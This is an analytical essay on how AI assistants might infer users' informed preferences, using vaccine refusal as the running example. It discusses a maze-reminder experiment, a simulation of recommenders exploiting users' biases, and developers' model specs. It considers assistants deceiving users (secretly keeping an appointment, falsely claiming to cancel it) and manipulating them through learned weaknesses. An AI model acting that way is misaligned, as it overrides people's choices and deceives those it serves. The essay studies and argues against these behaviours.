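David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that there is a single fully informed version of each person. To compare possible lives, the informed self would have to know what living each one is like, and some of that knowledge is hard to combine. Someone who has lived as a trader can't also know what monastery life is like for a person who has never known anything else. The informed self's advice could also depend on the order in which it learns things.

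However, many decisions need far less information. Priya, who avoided a tablet because she underestimated how often it works, only needs to know its success rate, not what other lives are like. Most questions about vaccine safety are similar. The objection is more serious for choices such as whether to have children or enter a religious order.

Even for simple decisions, somebody has to choose which facts to present and how. A vaccine's rate of serious harm and a video of the one child it harmed may both be accurate, but they could lead a parent to different choices.

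Information can also change what a person values. L. A. Paul (2014) argues that becoming a parent may alter someone's preferences so much that they can't use their present ones to judge it in advance. Watching a film of a routine knee operation might put a patient off having it, even if they learn nothing new about its risks or benefits. An assistant could respond by correcting only the person's probabilities and leaving their intrinsic values alone. The informed preference would then take account of the operation's success rate but not the patient's disgust at the film. This works if the person's values are fairly settled. But people often find out what matters to them by learning about their options, and in those cases there may be no fixed values for the assistant to hold constant.

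The adviser may also be wrong about the facts. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. An assistant has to use its own beliefs to estimate what a person would want if they were informed. If those beliefs are wrong or incomplete, it might urge a vaccine on someone severely allergic to an ingredient. It also talks to many people and could repeat the same mistake with all of them.

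An assistant that thinks a person is mistaken shouldn't keep quiet just because it could be wrong, since people make mistakes too. But because it could be wrong, it should prefer actions that give someone else a chance to catch the error. For example, it should share its evidence rather than act on its conclusion without telling the person, so that they can check the evidence with a doctor or mention an allergy it didn't know about.

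### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose an adult asks an assistant to cancel a vaccination appointment. The assistant may think the request comes from a false belief when it comes from a value, or the reverse.

| What the assistant does | If it takes a value for an error | If it takes an error for a value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what the person believes | Takes a little time, and the person may feel they have to justify themselves | Costs little, because the answer may reveal the error |
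| Offers evidence | Misses the person's real reason and may sound condescending | May choose evidence about the wrong thing, and leave the false belief alone |
| Complies | Costs little, apart from any unwanted warnings | Helps the person do something they wouldn't want if they knew the facts |
| Declines | Denies them legitimate help | Leaves the false belief in place, and may add a moral judgement they don't deserve |
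| Acts on the value it has inferred | Overrides a choice they really meant | Bases later decisions on a value they don't hold |

The last action is the most dangerous under either mistake. Observer A mistook a false belief for indifference, then advised a caring parent to stay at home with a feverish child. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake might tell the user it has cancelled the appointment when it hasn't.

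Invented numbers show how the costs compare. Let there be a 75% chance that a false belief explains the request. Cancelling an appointment that the person would have kept if informed costs 10. Secretly keeping one that they really don't want costs 40, and secretly keeping one that they would have wanted costs nothing. Asking for their reason and offering evidence costs 0.5 and corrects a false belief 60% of the time, after which the assistant does what the person says. The expected costs are:

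- cancel at once: 0.75 × 10 = 7.5
- ask, offer evidence, then follow the answer: 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.5
- secretly keep the appointment: 0.25 × 40 = 10

Asking is clearly best. The 60% figure is optimistic, given the modest results from trials of AI conversations, but even at 10% the loss from asking is 7.25, slightly less than the loss from cancelling at once.

If the assistant is more than about 90% confident and the success rate is the original 60%, secretly keeping the appointment has the lowest expected loss. But high confidence is poor protection against the worst outcome. Observer A was 99% sure of a false conclusion because its behavioural model left out the true explanation.

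Many people would also say that deceiving a competent adult about their own medical appointment is wrong, however sure the assistant is. On this view, the person's right to decide rules out some options, and the calculation only ranks the rest. Similarly, a doctor has to ask a patient before operating, even when certain that the patient would agree.

### Reminding or advising

Zhu and colleagues tested a simple version of the choice between informing and advising. Their assistant watches a simulated user in the T-maze, where the user has to remember an object in order to choose the right arm. The assistant can see the whole maze, but not what the user remembers or how forgetful the user is. It infers both from the user's actions with the nested particle filter described earlier. At each step it has three options:

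- do nothing, at no cost
- remind the user of something they saw, at a small cost
- tell the user which way to go, at a higher cost.

The assistant receives the user's reward minus a penalty for helping, and it learned by trial and error which kind of help to give. It gave little help to simulated users who lost each memory with a probability of up to 0.3 per step. It gave many more reminders and more direct advice to those with rates from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice, because these users soon forget reminders. It usually helped near the end of an attempt, just before the user had to choose an arm. Timing matters because a restored memory has a 36% chance of lasting two more steps at a rate of 0.4 and a 1% chance at 0.9.

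A reminder works like evidence, since it changes the user's belief and lets the user choose. Direct advice changes the user's action without changing the belief. The simulated users always trust a reminder, but they take advice only when they are uncertain what to do, so a user who is confidently wrong will ignore advice.

That makes the assistant's task easier than it would be in many real disagreements. A parent who distrusts health agencies may reject an accurate fact as readily as a recommendation. The assistant also knows the truth about the maze and what the user wants, so it can't get the facts wrong or mistake a value for an error. It is penalized for interrupting the user, but the user can't refuse help. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to match its help to a known kind of forgetfulness. Zhu and colleagues report what help the assistant gave and when, but not how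 much more often users succeeded with that help.

### Exploiting what the assistant knows

Recognising a mistake requires knowledge of how people go wrong, which an assistant could also use against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. A system with information only about someone's values has to offer them something they want if it is to get anything in return, while a system with information only about their irrationalities can exploit them and give nothing back.

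Their example is a program that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers. If D is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E is the squared distance between the video and the user's weaknesses, then

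P(watches to the end) = exp(−D − E)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × D

The value is relative to whatever else the user could have done with the time. Suppose a good film has D = 0.05 and E = 0.8. The user has a 43% chance of finishing it, and it is worth +5 to them. A manipulative clip with D = 0.25 and E = 0.1 has a 70% chance of being finished and is worth −15 to them, but the program picks the clip.

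In simulations averaged over 150 users, a program that knew everything about the user got its video watched about 77% of the time and left users about 2.4 points worse off. A program that always chose the video the user would most prefer got it watched 46% of the time but left users about 3 points better off. Programs that started out knowing only the user's preferences did less harm at first than those that started out knowing only the user's weaknesses. But they learned the weaknesses from what users watched, and then did more harm.

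Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases and working back from behaviour to values. This is a problem for the methods in the earlier sections, which need a model of people's mistakes to avoid misreading them. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, that the goal of maximising viewing caused much of the harm. Every program designed to maximise viewing harmed its users, including the one that began with only their preferences. Withholding information about users' weaknesses from that program only delayed the harm.

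The warning still applies to an assistant that has learned which false belief makes a parent refuse a vaccine. An assistant that earns commission could use that belief to sell the parent a useless "detox" kit. An assistant trying to help could exaggerate the danger of measles because it has learned that this parent responds to fear. The child might benefit, but the parent would have acted on a new false belief.

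### Refusing for oneself and for a child

An adult has a strong claim to decide whether to be vaccinated. If they refuse, an assistant can usually ask why, offer the relevant evidence once and then help with the request, which could mean writing a polite message to the clinic. It should decline to forge a vaccination certificate, whatever the person believes, because the forgery would deceive other people. If the disease spreads from person to person, the decision may also affect others, and a user who lives with a newborn baby or someone having chemotherapy may want to consider the risk to that person.

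A parent's refusal is different because the child bears most of the risk. Parents have authority over such decisions largely because they usually know their children well and care about them. A parent's informed preference protects the child only if the parent cares about the child. The table uses the numbers from the earlier vaccine example to show how likely each parent is to vaccinate after different kinds of help.

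| Parent | No help | Accepts the true risk | Appointment with no trouble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, false belief | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Indifferent, false belief | 20% | 29% | 40% | 52% |
| Indifferent, true belief | 29% | 29% | 52% | 52% |

A caring parent needs only evidence, while an easier appointment does more than evidence for an indifferent one. An assistant that can't tell which kind of parent it is talking to can offer both with little downside. But it can't rely on the parent's informed preferences to protect an indifferent parent's child, because that parent would still refuse about half the time even when informed.

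Sometimes the most useful fact is one that helps a person act on their values rather than one that corrects a belief. In the UK, parents who object to the pork gelatine in the children's nasal flu vaccine can ask for an injection without it. An assistant that mistook their objection for a worry about safety would send them data on side effects instead of telling them about the injection.

An assistant is justified in persisting more when a parent's decision affects a child than when an adult is deciding about their own body. If an unvaccinated child has a deep, dirty wound, the assistant should say plainly that the child needs urgent medical care because of the risk of tetanus, even if the parent asked only how to clean the wound. But the assistant isn't justified in acting without the parent's knowledge, because it usually has only one person's account. Doctors and courts can sometimes override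 parents, but they can examine the child or hear evidence from both sides.

### What developers tell their models to do

*Introducing the Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. One was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* includes the objection that it is good if information changes someone's mind. It also includes a proposal that models separate facts from values and give advice in the form "if X is what you value then do Y". That form suits an assistant that is unsure whether a person has a mistaken belief or unusual values. The assistant can tell a parent that the vaccine is the safer choice for someone who wants to protect the child from serious illness, without assuming that the parent does or doesn't want this.

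In its October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. It let users easily override as many rules as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic, and told models to ask clarifying questions when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version also added examples of how to acknowledge the feelings of distressed users with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing the inaccurate ideas. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

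On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its AI model guidelines around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

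The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a rule close to the idea of an informed preference. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. The user still decides, but the model has to judge how likely regret must be before it asks. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

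Anthropic relies more openly on the model's judgement. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude may influence people's beliefs through evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. That would rule out frightening a parent with exaggerated claims about measles. The guidance on activities that endanger only the user covers many adults who refuse a vaccine for themselves. It doesn't cover a parent who refuses one for a child, so Claude has to judge how to weigh the parent's wishes against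 the risk to the child.
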